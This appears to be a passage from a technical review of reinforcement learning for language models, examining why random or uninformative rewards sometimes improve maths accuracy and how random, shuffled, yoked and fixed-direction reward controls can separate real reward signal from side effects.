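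Many methods for training with little or no supervision were developed on Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues reran two of them on ten models. The first, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on test questions without their answers and rewards responses that match the model's current majority answer. The second, one-shot RL, trains a model on one problem with a known answer. On Qwen models, both methods matched the results of training on correct answers. On the Llama and OLMo2 models, they usually produced no gain.

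The reruns may somewhat understate how well one-shot RL works. Shao and colleagues used the same training problem for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models might need different problems. They also left out a term in the original training objective that encourages varied answers. Their version brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' released model scored 71.2%. Some of the failures on other models might disappear with better settings.

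Wu and colleagues tested the same methods and found that how well a model fit the task before training predicted the results better than its model family did. TTRL raised Llama from 60.4% to 83.6% on Operation but left it at 0.8% on SynLogic. It raised Qwen from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500 but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic. In one-shot RL, the choice of training problem mattered less than expected. Qwen reached 65.2% on MATH-500 with a carefully selected problem, and 58.7% and 63.0% with randomly chosen ones.

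Majority votes and single problems with known answers carry information, and TTRL even added 8.7 points to Llama's score on MATH-500, where the prior fit was weak. So a reward that fails on another model family may still carry information. The benefit of an informative reward is clearest on tasks where the model has little existing ability for training to elicit. On SynLogic, for example, correct rewards helped Qwen far more than any other rewards did.

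## How can an optimiser turn an uninformative reward into a gain?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on MATH-500 when a coin flip decided the reward for each response in training. No change to a model can raise its average reward with such rewards, so one would expect the model to fluctuate around its starting point. Some researchers attribute the gain to the training algorithm's clipping rule, and others to the state of the model before training.

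### Why the average update is zero

The probabilities that a policy gives to all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, whatever its parameters are. When the parameters change slightly, the gains and losses in probability must cancel:

Σ ∇π(y | x) = 0

The sum runs over all responses y. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, this is also an average over responses sampled from the policy:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = 0

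If the reward r is independent of the response, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[r ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[r] × E[∇ log π(y | x)] = 0

GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, but Mao and colleagues prove that its average update is also zero. If a fair coin sets the rewards for a fixed group of responses, swapping all heads and tails gives an equally likely set of rewards and reverses the sign of every advantage, so the two updates cancel. With a biased coin, every response in the group still has the same average advantage, and the advantages sum to zero, so that average is zero. In the earlier example of a single reward among 16 responses, each response has a 1 in 16 chance of an advantage of +3.87 and a 15 in 16 chance of −0.26, which average to zero.

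Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't favour any response when the rewards are random. But the proof requires the advantages to be independent of everything else in the update. They are independent if the policy being updated is the one that wrote the responses (on-policy training) and nothing is clipped. If the algorithm reuses a batch, the next update starts from parameters that the same rewards have already changed. Clipping also breaks the symmetry between positive and negative advantages, because it applies a different limit to each.

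### A single run is a random walk

Updates that average zero across runs can still move the model a long way in any one run. When coin flips set the rewards, the squared advantages in every group with both heads and tails average exactly 1, as they do in a mixed group scored by an answer key. GRPO therefore weights responses in these groups as heavily under random rewards as under correct ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation only about doubles the differences between coin-flip rewards, but it has a much larger effect when an AI judge barely distinguishes between answers. For the earlier scores, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.59, it multiplies the differences by 37. If those differences are only random variation in the judge's output, the policy receives noise at the same strength as a real signal.

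Over N steps of equal size, a consistent signal moves a model N step lengths along a given direction, while noise that is independent at each step typically moves it about √N. Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400 updates, so noise alone could move the model about 49 step lengths.

Such a movement can change a test score without any information about correctness. Take the code-writing habit that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 60.9% of answers right with code and 28.0% without. Suppose that the share of answers with code follows a logistic curve in one parameter, and that chance moves this parameter one unit up or down:

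| | Answers with code | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 49.4% |
| Chance moves the parameter up | 83% | 55.5% |
| Chance moves the parameter down | 41% | 41.4% |

A researcher who ran only the lucky seed would report a gain of six points. The average share of answers with code also falls, from 65% to 62%, even though the average movement of the parameter is zero. This happens because the curve bends. Mao and colleagues give the general formula for a smoothly varying behaviour f:

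E[change in f] ≈ (η² / 2) × tr(∇²f · C)

Here η is the learning rate, ∇²f the curvature of f, C the covariance of the updates, and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise can raise or lower a behaviour on average, depending on the curvature. If a model scores close to zero, its score can rise much further than it can fall, so random changes may well raise its average score.

Selection can then turn a random walk into an apparent improvement. Mao and colleagues trained twelve snapshots of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards, eight times each. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled test, but only 15 finished at that level. Reporting each run's best checkpoint would have given a much better result than the training usually produced. Choosing one of eight finished runs by its test score adds at most three bits of information about the right answers, but that can be enough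 to pick an excellent model over a useless one.

### The case for clipping

A random walk explains why seeds differ, but gains that recur across seeds require something that tilts the walk. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and ε the clip ratio, typically 0.2. A positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability is more than 1.2 times the old value. A negative advantage stops pushing it down once the probability is less than 0.8 times the old value. The effect depends on how probable the token was to begin with:

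| Old probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Largest rise before clipping | Largest fall before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.15 (no clipping) | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The likely token's upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops a lucky reward from raising it. Clipping does stop an unlucky penalty from lowering it past 0.68. The same is true of every token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83: rewards are never clipped, but penalties are. For the unlikely token, clipping stops both after a tiny change. Even if that token rose by the full 20% in every batch, it would need 21 batches to get from 0.02 to above 0.85. Once a token passes a limit, its own reward or penalty stops pushing it further, but updates to other tokens can still do so.

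On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendencies include writing code, which happens to work well. This can also explain why other models show no gain or get worse, if their tendencies are less useful.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the algorithm matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems with four methods. Two of them clip: GRPO and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping rule. The other two, RLOO and REBEL, do not. RLOO multiplies each response's ∇ log π by its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. REBEL fits the policy so that the difference between two responses' gains in log-probability matches the difference between their rewards, which averages zero if the rewards are random.

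Under RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, and with GRPO they improved the model on one seed and made it worse on another.

Oertell and colleagues then ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with random payoffs. Both options were equally good on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, favoured neither option, but GRPO drifted toward whichever one the learner was initially more likely to choose, as the clipping account predicts.

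Apart from a constant factor, RLOO's advantages are the same as GRPO's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Since that division doesn't bias random rewards, the bias in the bandit probably came from clipping or reusing batches. But a bias toward the more likely option can't explain why GRPO helped with one seed and hurt with another, when both runs started from the same model.

### Gains without clipping

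In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often clipping takes effect when Qwen2.5-Math-7B is trained on DeepScaleR with coin-flip rewards. They used Shao and colleagues' settings, except that their prompt asked for the final answer in a box. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They also proved that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it.

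The bound is weaker evidence than it seems for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, because it compares absolute sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no preferred direction, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent push grows in proportion to that number. A push one seventeenth as strong as the noise would catch up with it after 17², or 289, updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs had more than eight times as many. The true correction may be far below the bound and may not always point the same way, but its small size alone doesn't rule out a meaningful learning signal.

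The runs without clipping are more convincing. Their accuracy often improved, whereas some runs with clipping got worse. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed, so clipping does help stabilise training. When Chen and colleagues made clipping stricter on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones still ended up near 70%.

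Mao and colleagues also found gains without clipping. In an early set of 55 runs, clipping was switched on, but no token moved far enough to trigger it. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four responses still gained more than ten points, though none of the 15 with groups of eight did. They also note that Shao and colleagues' own appendix reports occasional high scores without clipping. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a gain, though it may contribute to some.

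These findings are hard to reconcile with the flat curves under RLOO, which doesn't clip either. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as high, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response instead of 4,096. A random walk moves less far at a lower learning rate, which may explain the flat curves but not why the GRPO curves moved so much in the same study.

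Random rewards can improve a model's accuracy without making it more confident, and greater confidence does not guarantee a gain. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses, so a confident policy has low entropy. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve either way. On a harder training set, entropy fell while accuracy got worse. For a policy with only two options, they calculate that an unclipped random update lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raises it otherwise.

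### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call reward misalignment. Coin flips reward some wrong answers and fail to reward some right ones. Suppose that n of the G responses in a group are correct. Compared with perfect rewards, the correct responses lose on average

n(G − n) / G

of their total reward above the group mean. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance shrinks in the same way. This would explain why training is smoother for a model that starts near 70% than for one that starts near 50%.

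But the formula is symmetric, so the loss is also 1.75 if only two responses are correct. You can't tell a strong model from a very weak one by the size of the loss, so Chen and colleagues also consider which kind of error causes it. They prove that as a strong model gets stronger, a shrinking share of the loss comes from groups in which rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved under random rewards with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. When the training problems came from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first.

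The account still doesn't explain the improvement. With perfect rewards, the n correct responses in a group of G would score a total of n(G − n)/G above the group mean. Coin-flip rewards remove exactly that amount on average, leaving zero for strong and weak models alike. A model that loses less is likely to be steadier, but nothing in the calculation pushes it toward right answers.

Clay and colleagues observed that OLMo 3 collapsed on GSM8K under random rewards, which is also hard to explain on this account. The model started at 86%, so it should have been relatively safe unless the training prompts were much harder for it than the test.

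### The same responses and rewards, but different models

In the experiment described earlier, Mao and colleagues used two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B to separate the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them. One snapshot is from just before the start of mid-training, the stage with more carefully selected data, and the other is from just after it. The training used no clipping and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

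| Responses written by | Snapshot trained | Mean gain in points | Mean change in either direction | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 | 13.6 | 3 of 16 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2 of 16 |
| Later | Later | 13.7 | 14.3 | 6 of 16 |

Within each pair, the same wrong answers received rewards and the same right answers did not. Reward misalignment therefore can't explain why the later snapshot gained more, though it may still help explain why the results depend on who wrote the responses.

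The bottom row also shows more than a symmetric random walk. When the later snapshot trained on its own responses, 13 of 16 runs finished above the starting score and two below. When it trained on the earlier snapshot's responses, six runs finished higher and nine lower, but a few very large gains made the average change positive.

Only one of the six comparisons that Mao and colleagues planned in advance survived correction for multiple testing. It showed that, with the earlier snapshot's responses, the later snapshot's score changed more, regardless of direction. The results also depend on the scoring method. Some models answer the question and then invent another one, and the scoring program may pick up a number from the invented question. If the program ignores the invented question and everything after it, the earlier snapshot starts at 41.5% and falls to between 21% and 29% on average,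 while the later one starts at 14.5% and rises to about 39%. The later snapshot still benefits more, but the training now appears to harm the earlier one instead of having little effect on it. Part of the later snapshot's advantage may be that its lower starting score had less room to fall.

### What the prompt contributes

Mao and colleagues next replaced the mathematics question in each training prompt with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they replaced that with random tokens too. They ran 32 seeds per condition, starting from a snapshot from the end of mid-training that scored 20.5%, and always tested the model on real problems.

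Without the instruction, every test result in every run was between 14.5% and 23%. With it, one run reached 68.5% and four gained more than ten points, but eight fell to 5% or less, and the average fell to 17.5%. Half of the runs with the instruction moved up or down by more than ten points, while none of the runs without it did. This is strong evidence that the instruction, or something that accompanied it, made the model's mathematical behaviour easier to change. The evidence that it made improvement more likely is weak, because four gains to none could easily be chance.

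The reward contained no information in either condition, so the difference must come from the prompts. An instruction to solve a problem makes the model produce something like mathematical reasoning, even if there is no problem to solve, and random updates then alter the habits it uses on real problems. Random text without the instruction doesn't produce this reasoning, so the updates mostly change other behaviour.

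Real mathematics questions were no better as training material, producing three large gains and 15 collapses in 32 runs. The highest score, 86.5%, came from a run on unrelated general-knowledge questions with the mathematics instruction. That run was still at 18.5% after 400 of its 500 steps. Another run with the same kind of prompts reached 86.0% at step 300 but finished at 22.5%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar contrast. Over eight seeds per condition, its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it.

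### Three stages and "reachability"

To see when this sensitivity develops, Mao and colleagues trained 37 snapshots of OLMo-2-7B with correct and with random rewards, on newly generated arithmetic problems. They distinguish three stages:

| Stage | Example snapshot | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | after 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
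| Receptive | after 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The order of the stages is clearer than the last stage. Across the twelve mid-training snapshots, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. The mid-training data included school-level word problems similar to the test, so the change may reflect practice on this kind of task more than a general stage of development. Some of the improvement depends on lenient scoring. All 15 random-reward runs that finished at 50% or higher fell below 50% when the scoring program required the requested answer format. In smaller sets of runs on programming and on looking up invented facts, the stages occurred in a broadly similar order but at different times.

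Mao and colleagues call the underlying property reachability. It is the best average performance that training can achieve from a given starting model, within a fixed budget and using a permitted set of methods:

Reach(θ₀) = sup E[J(𝒜(θ₀))]

In this formula, θ₀ is the starting model, 𝒜 is a permitted training method, J is the score of the trained model, and sup is the highest value over all permitted methods. If the permitted methods are those that never use the right answers, random-reward training is one of them, so its average gain is a lower bound on what the model could gain without those answers.

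Two snapshots that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55.0% in their best runs with correct rewards, so current accuracy alone doesn't show what a model can reach through training. This supports the view that a model's prior state helps determine what training achieves, but it doesn't explain how random updates improve the model. Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open and accept that it may be superficial, such as a better way of choosing each next token. We can also learn little from the lower bound about snapshots that random rewards harmed on average.

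### Changing the prior directly

Snapshots from different points in training differ in many ways. Clay and colleagues controlled the prior more directly. They fine-tuned copies of one model to make a particular film quotation more or less likely, then trained all the copies with a reward of 1 for producing it and 0 otherwise.

The untouched Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in 0.5% of attempts before this training and 10% afterwards. A copy that started at 14% reached 98.7%. A copy that started at 0% stayed there because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. Qwen2-7B, also untouched, rose from 3.5% to 99.9%.

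A more detailed reward could make up for a weak prior. When Clay and colleagues rewarded partial matches, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. Its success rate rose from about 4% to 10% when they rewarded only the right final answer, and to 92% when an AI judge gave partial credit for five intermediate results. The model clearly learned from the judge's scores, but this was only one problem, and the researchers had worked out its solution steps in advance.

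All of these rewards were informative, so the experiment shows that the prior affects how well a model learns from a real signal. For random rewards, Clay and colleagues correctly point out that a model produces likely responses more often and so is rewarded for them more often. But it is also penalised for them more often, and the derivation above shows that the two effects cancel on average. Their explanation therefore still needs something that biases the random walk.

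They did find that the choice of prompts matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy stayed low on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, but on a broad set of chat prompts it jumped at the first step and remained high. They suggest that repeated training on narrow prompts sharpens a model's existing habits, which helps or hurts depending on whether those habits are good. However, accuracy improved while entropy rose in some of Chen and colleagues' runs, so sharpening can't be the only route to a gain.

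### Which explanations fit together

Most of the accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Random rewards keep changing the model, the prompts influence which habits change, and the model's prior state affects whether those changes help. Clipping can bias the changes toward behaviour that was already likely. The main disagreement is over whether the gains depend on this bias, and evidence from unclipped runs suggests they don't.

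None of the accounts fully explains a gain that recurs across seeds without clipping, though curvature is a possible cause. Meaningless Latin text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, so its starting score seems to have been fragile. Successful runs ended near 70% however strict the clipping was. One conjecture is that almost any disturbance can move this model from a poor way of answering to a better, more stable one. This would not apply to models that already answer as well as they can.

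The accounts also can't predict how large a gain an uninformative reward will produce with a new model. In these experiments the result changed with the snapshot, the prompts, the seed and possibly the group size, so a baseline measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

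## What do random, shuffled and yoked rewards control for?

To measure how much a model gains without an informative reward, a researcher has to train the same model again, with the same prompts and optimiser, on scores unrelated to its answers. Some ways of producing these scores also change the size of the advantages, the number of groups that produce an update, or how the rewards change over time. Any of these side effects could explain a difference between the control and the real run.

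### No update and constant reward

The simplest control is to test the starting model without training it. This test must use the same prompt, sampling settings and program for extracting answers as the test of the trained model, because changing the prompt alone can move a score by many points.

The control must also get the same number of attempts. *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026), a student project, took 800 failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles and gave a small model a second try at each. The second try succeeded 38 times with a message about the specific error, 30 times with a message about some other failed attempt, and 55 times with a fresh start and no message. Without the fresh-start control, the 38 successes would have looked like a benefit of feedback.

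A constant reward keeps the whole training program running but gives every response the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward has no effect, but other terms in the training objective may still act. In the GRPO objective that Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, writes out, each token adds a KL penalty of

β(u − log u − 1)

where β is 0.04 and u is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current policy. At the start u is 1, and both the penalty and its slope are zero, so the penalty alone can't move the model. The optimiser also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with Fetanat's settings this adds up to at most 0.004% over 4,000 steps.

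With this objective, a constant-reward run should end almost exactly where it began. If the model changes noticeably, the code has a bug or some other part of the training is affecting it. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a large effect of the second kind. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text-based game, and in some runs also trained it to write what it would observe next. Over three seeds, this second objective raised the average success rate from about 47% to 61%. But when Wang shuffled the target texts so that they no longer matched the situation, the average was 62%, so the gain apparently came from the extra updates rather than the content of the texts. A control that changed only the reward would have missed this, because the texts entered through a separate objective.

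A real reward can also become constant by accident. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a test of the result with a judge's score for the reasoning. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks them exactly as the test alone would. When a model trained with the judge does no better than one trained without it, the first thing to check is how much the judge's scores vary within groups.

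### Coin flips

For a coin-flip reward, a random number generator replaces the judge and gives each response 1 or 0 with equal probability. The prompts, the number of steps and the clipping rule stay the same. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple measure of how much signal a pass-or-fail reward contains:

J = 1 − (share of correct responses rejected) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones has a J of 0.50. A random reward that accepts any response with probability p rejects correct responses with probability 1 − p and accepts wrong ones with probability p, so its J is zero for every p.

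Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are coin flips, replacing the answer key with any other key doesn't change the probability of any possible course of training. This holds only if the key isn't used in any training decision, including when to stop and which checkpoint to keep.

This condition is easy to break without noticing. Microsoft AI's filter, for example, keeps a problem only if between 5% and 80% of its first 16 responses earn a reward. If coin flips also decide these rewards, the filter keeps about 99% of problems, including many that the real run would discard as too easy or too hard. If the real verifier decides them, both runs train on similar problems, but the choice of problems gives the random-reward run some information about correctness. Filtering with the real verifier is better for measuring what the scores add, but a gain in that run no longer shows what the model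 can achieve without an answer key.

A fair coin also usually has a different pass rate from the judge, which changes how often the model updates. In groups of eight, a fair coin gives every response the same score less than 1% of the time. If a judge accepts each response with 90% probability, about 43% of groups get identical scores and produce no update. The fair-coin run would learn from about 75% more groups than the judge run.

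A rate-matched coin rewards responses at random, as often as the judge accepts them. It needs a separate rate for each prompt, and those rates have to follow the judge's as the policy changes. Suppose the judge accepts every response to half of the prompts and none to the other half. Its overall pass rate is 50%, but all responses to the same prompt get the same reward, so the real run learns nothing. A fair coin matches that overall rate but produces an update from almost every group of responses. If a gain appears with a fair coin and disappears with a rate-matched one, it probably depended on the number or size of the updates.

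If a model repeatedly improves under a coin-flip reward, it can improve in this set-up without any information from the scores. The real reward then has to beat that gain, not just the starting score. The difference between the two gains measures how much the information in the scores helped this model, which may be less than it would help another. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the difference was only 7.7 points, partly because Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a lot of ability that almost any training could bring out.

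If coin-flip rewards produce no gain, that result applies only to the model and set-up tested. A Llama run that shows no gain, for instance, can't serve as the baseline for a Qwen model trained on a judge's rewards. The result also means little unless the same set-up can produce a gain with a good reward. The earliest OLMo-2 snapshots, for example, barely improved even with correct rewards. Where possible, the comparison should therefore include a run with a reward already known to be informative.

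### Shuffling the judge's own scores

With a shuffled reward, the judge scores each prompt's group of responses as usual, and the program then randomly reassigns those scores within the group. In the earlier example, a judge gave four answers to a medical question the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the resulting advantages and one or two possible outcomes for each control.

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
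|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's real scores | +1.30 | +0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, heads for C only | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Coin flip, heads for A and D | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Scores shuffled among all four | −1.30 | +1.30 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Scores shuffled only between A and C and between B and D | −0.56 | +0.56 | +1.30 | −1.30 |

Four scores can be shuffled among four answers in 24 ways, all of which produce the same four advantages, so shuffling changes only which answer gets which advantage. Coin-flip rewards can never produce this set, because their advantages are all zero in one group out of eight and otherwise have sizes of 1.00, 1.73 or 0.58. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) points out that independent random scores do not preserve the ties and spread of the real ones, and describes a shuffle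 of this kind as the closer match.

The shuffle must allow an answer to keep its own score by chance. When all 24 orderings of the four scores are equally likely, every answer has an average advantage of zero. If no answer could keep its own score, the best answer would always receive one of the other three. Its average advantage would be −1.30/3, or −0.43, and the worst answer's would be +0.43. The "uninformative" control would then train the model toward answers the judge scores low.

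If the real reward produces a reliably larger gain than the shuffled one, the judge's scores contain useful information about which responses to prefer. If the gains are equal, training would have worked as well with the scores in any order, at least on that test.

The last row of the table shows a shuffle that moves scores only between answers of similar length. Suppose A and C are long and B and D are short. Averaged over the possible shuffles, each long answer has an advantage of +0.37 and each short one −0.37. This keeps the judge's preference for longer answers in this group but removes its preferences for A over C and for B over D. If a model gains as much from these scores as from the real ones, the judge may have contributed only a preference for length or for something correlated with it. The method works for other features too, but it needs large groups, because an answer without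 a counterpart of similar length keeps its real score.

Even fully shuffling rewards within groups preserves some of the judge's information. If the judge gives every answer to an easy question the same score, that group produces no update with or without shuffling, so the judge still influences which prompts the model learns from.

Shuffling scores across prompts removes this influence. It pools the scores from a whole batch and reassigns them at random, which keeps the overall distribution but changes the mix of scores within each group. Suppose a second prompt in the example has four answers that all scored 0.9. With the real scores, only the first prompt produces an update. After a shuffle across both prompts, both produce one in six cases out of seven. A cleaner version swaps whole sets of scores between prompts, so the number of groups with an update stays the same. If a gain appears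 with shuffling within groups but not with this swap, the judge was probably helping by selecting prompts.

Researchers can also use a shuffle to inspect a reward before training. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) examines a method that compares a model's rewards with those of other models on the same prompt. On identical batches, the other models' real rewards reversed the sign of an advantage less often than rewards shuffled across prompts did. The real rewards therefore had some structure, but a comparison on fixed batches can't show whether that structure improves a model.

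### Yoked rewards

Shuffling matches the real run exactly only at the first step. After that, the two policies diverge, so the judge scores different answers in each run. If the shuffled model gets worse, its scores may fall, and the number of groups with differing scores may change.

A yoked reward replays the scores from the real run. The researcher records every score in that run, then trains a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts in the same order. The second model's third response to a prompt receives the score that the first model's third response received, whatever the new response contains. This preserves the number of groups that produce an update at each step and any gradual rise in the scores, and it needs no more calls to the judge. An improvement in the second model would show that this schedule of rewards and the optimiser are enough to produce a gain, while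 no improvement would suggest that the real run needed scores that depended on its answers.

The two runs in this design must use different sampling seeds for the copied scores to be uninformative. If the seeds are the same, the second run's first responses are identical to the first run's, so the copied scores are correct for them. The two models then make the same update and write the same next responses, and they remain identical until the end of training.

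Yoked controls come from animal psychology. In a well-known experiment, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the other dogs, called the yoked dogs, later failed to learn to escape shocks, even when escape was possible.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, November 2026) reports a similar experiment with twin copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. In each round of a game, each copy chose A or B twice. The copy with control over its rewards had a 90% chance of a reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. After 64 updates, Schulz reset the optimiser and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer symbols and, in most runs,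 a different target.

The copies with control learned the new task faster in all eight pairs. Measured from each copy's starting point, their average gain was 4.02 points larger (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). Both groups reached about the same final performance, so they differed only in speed.

Schulz also trained reference copies without any reward, using only a small supervised exercise that all the copies shared. This is close to a constant-reward control, and it shows whether the difference came from the copies with control or the yoked copies. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, while the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, which could easily be chance. So informative rewards seem to have helped later learning, and there is little sign that uninformative rewards harmed it.

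Much of the benefit may have come from practice, since the copies with control gave the rewarded pair of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds and the yoked copies in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote all the answers in advance and trained both twins on the same ones in the same order. Each update contained eight rounds and two rewards. For one twin, the rewards always followed the answers B and then A, while for the other they went to two rounds chosen without regard to the answers, as in a shuffled reward. On a new and longer task, the first twin gained 8.67 points more on average and was ahead in all 16 pairs.

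This is strong evidence that the link between answers and rewards can matter even when the answers and the number of rewards are the same. But the models were small, only some of their weights changed, and a fixed rule decided the rewards, so it is unclear how far the result applies to models trained by a judge.

The first experiment suggests that a test right after training can miss some effects of a reward. The copies with control began behind their twins on two of the four targets, but after four updates they were ahead by about 10 and 12 points. Schulz proposes testing the effect in real training by reassigning rewards at random for a growing share of prompts. The same design would also help judge a reward on its current task. If the gain shrinks steadily as the share grows, it is hard to attribute to a side effect of one particular control.

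### A steady push in a meaningless direction

None of these random or shuffled rewards moves a model consistently in one direction, so a real reward may beat them simply because it moves the model further. This is a serious possibility for a model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may improve after almost any disturbance.

An arbitrary but consistent reward tests this. One way to make one is to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and score the response by how far its embedding lies along a randomly chosen direction that stays fixed throughout training. Similar responses then get similar scores, so the policy can learn to earn more reward, but what it learns has no intended connection with quality. A random score for each exact text would also be consistent, but the policy could hardly generalise from it.

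A gain under a reward that keeps pushing the model in one meaningless direction would suggest that a sustained push can help this model whatever the direction. If the model moves as far from its starting point as it does in the real run and still doesn't improve, movement alone is a poor explanation for the real gain. The test should use several directions, because a single one might happen to favour long answers or some other useful feature. Each direction should have almost no correlation with the judge's scores.

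Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, used a control of this kind with people. They asked 353 participants to design chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique by adjusting 21 features. In the last phase, each change produced a score from 0 to 100. For about half of the participants, the score measured how closely the chair resembled designs that other people had made for the same goal. The others received a "goal-agnostic" score, which had the same mathematical form but used random preferences that stayed fixed for each participant. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.05.

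Average scores rose by 19.12 points from the previous phase with the relevant score and by 9.64 with the arbitrary one. Participants reported referring to both about equally often. But the chairs made under the arbitrary score did better when the researchers rescored them for the intended goal, which suggests that people kept working toward that goal and partly ignored the score. We shouldn't expect a reinforcement learning policy to do the same, because the algorithm updates it toward whatever earns reward. The study is most useful here as an example of how to build the control.

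### What published runs have found

Few published training runs have shuffled a judge's own scores. The closest evidence comes from runs that replaced part of a reward with random scores or shuffled a different kind of signal.

The most direct comparison is in *PAPO* (2026), which trains a model on mathematics with two rewards. One checks the final answer, and the other uses a rubric to score the reasoning in correct responses. In the control runs, each correct response received a score drawn at random from three or five equally likely levels. Gwak and Ritter added a small bonus to a majority-vote reward. The bonus depended on how the model's uncertainty varied during a response, and in the control it was random. Wang rewarded the household agent for predicting its next observation and compared this with random rewards of the same variance.

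*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from a stronger model's word-by-word probabilities. Labels for right and wrong outcomes help decide how much weight each part receives. The control shuffled those labels across responses.

| Signal under test | Without the signal | Random or shuffled signal | Real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score for reasoning | 43.0 | 37.4 and 38.5 | 49.7 |
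| Bonus based on the model's uncertainty | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| Outcome labels | 43.4 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| Reward for predicting observations | 49.5 | 23.4 | 1.0 |

The figures are percentages, but each row uses a different test, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The rubric result is good evidence of a real signal. Compared with checking answers alone, the rubric raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while random scores lowered it by about 5. The harm from random scores may be somewhat exaggerated, because scores drawn with equal probability from each level are almost never identical across a large group of correct responses, whereas a judge may often give the whole group the same score. The random scores could therefore have caused more updates than the rubric did. Shuffling the rubric's own scores would have avoided this problem.

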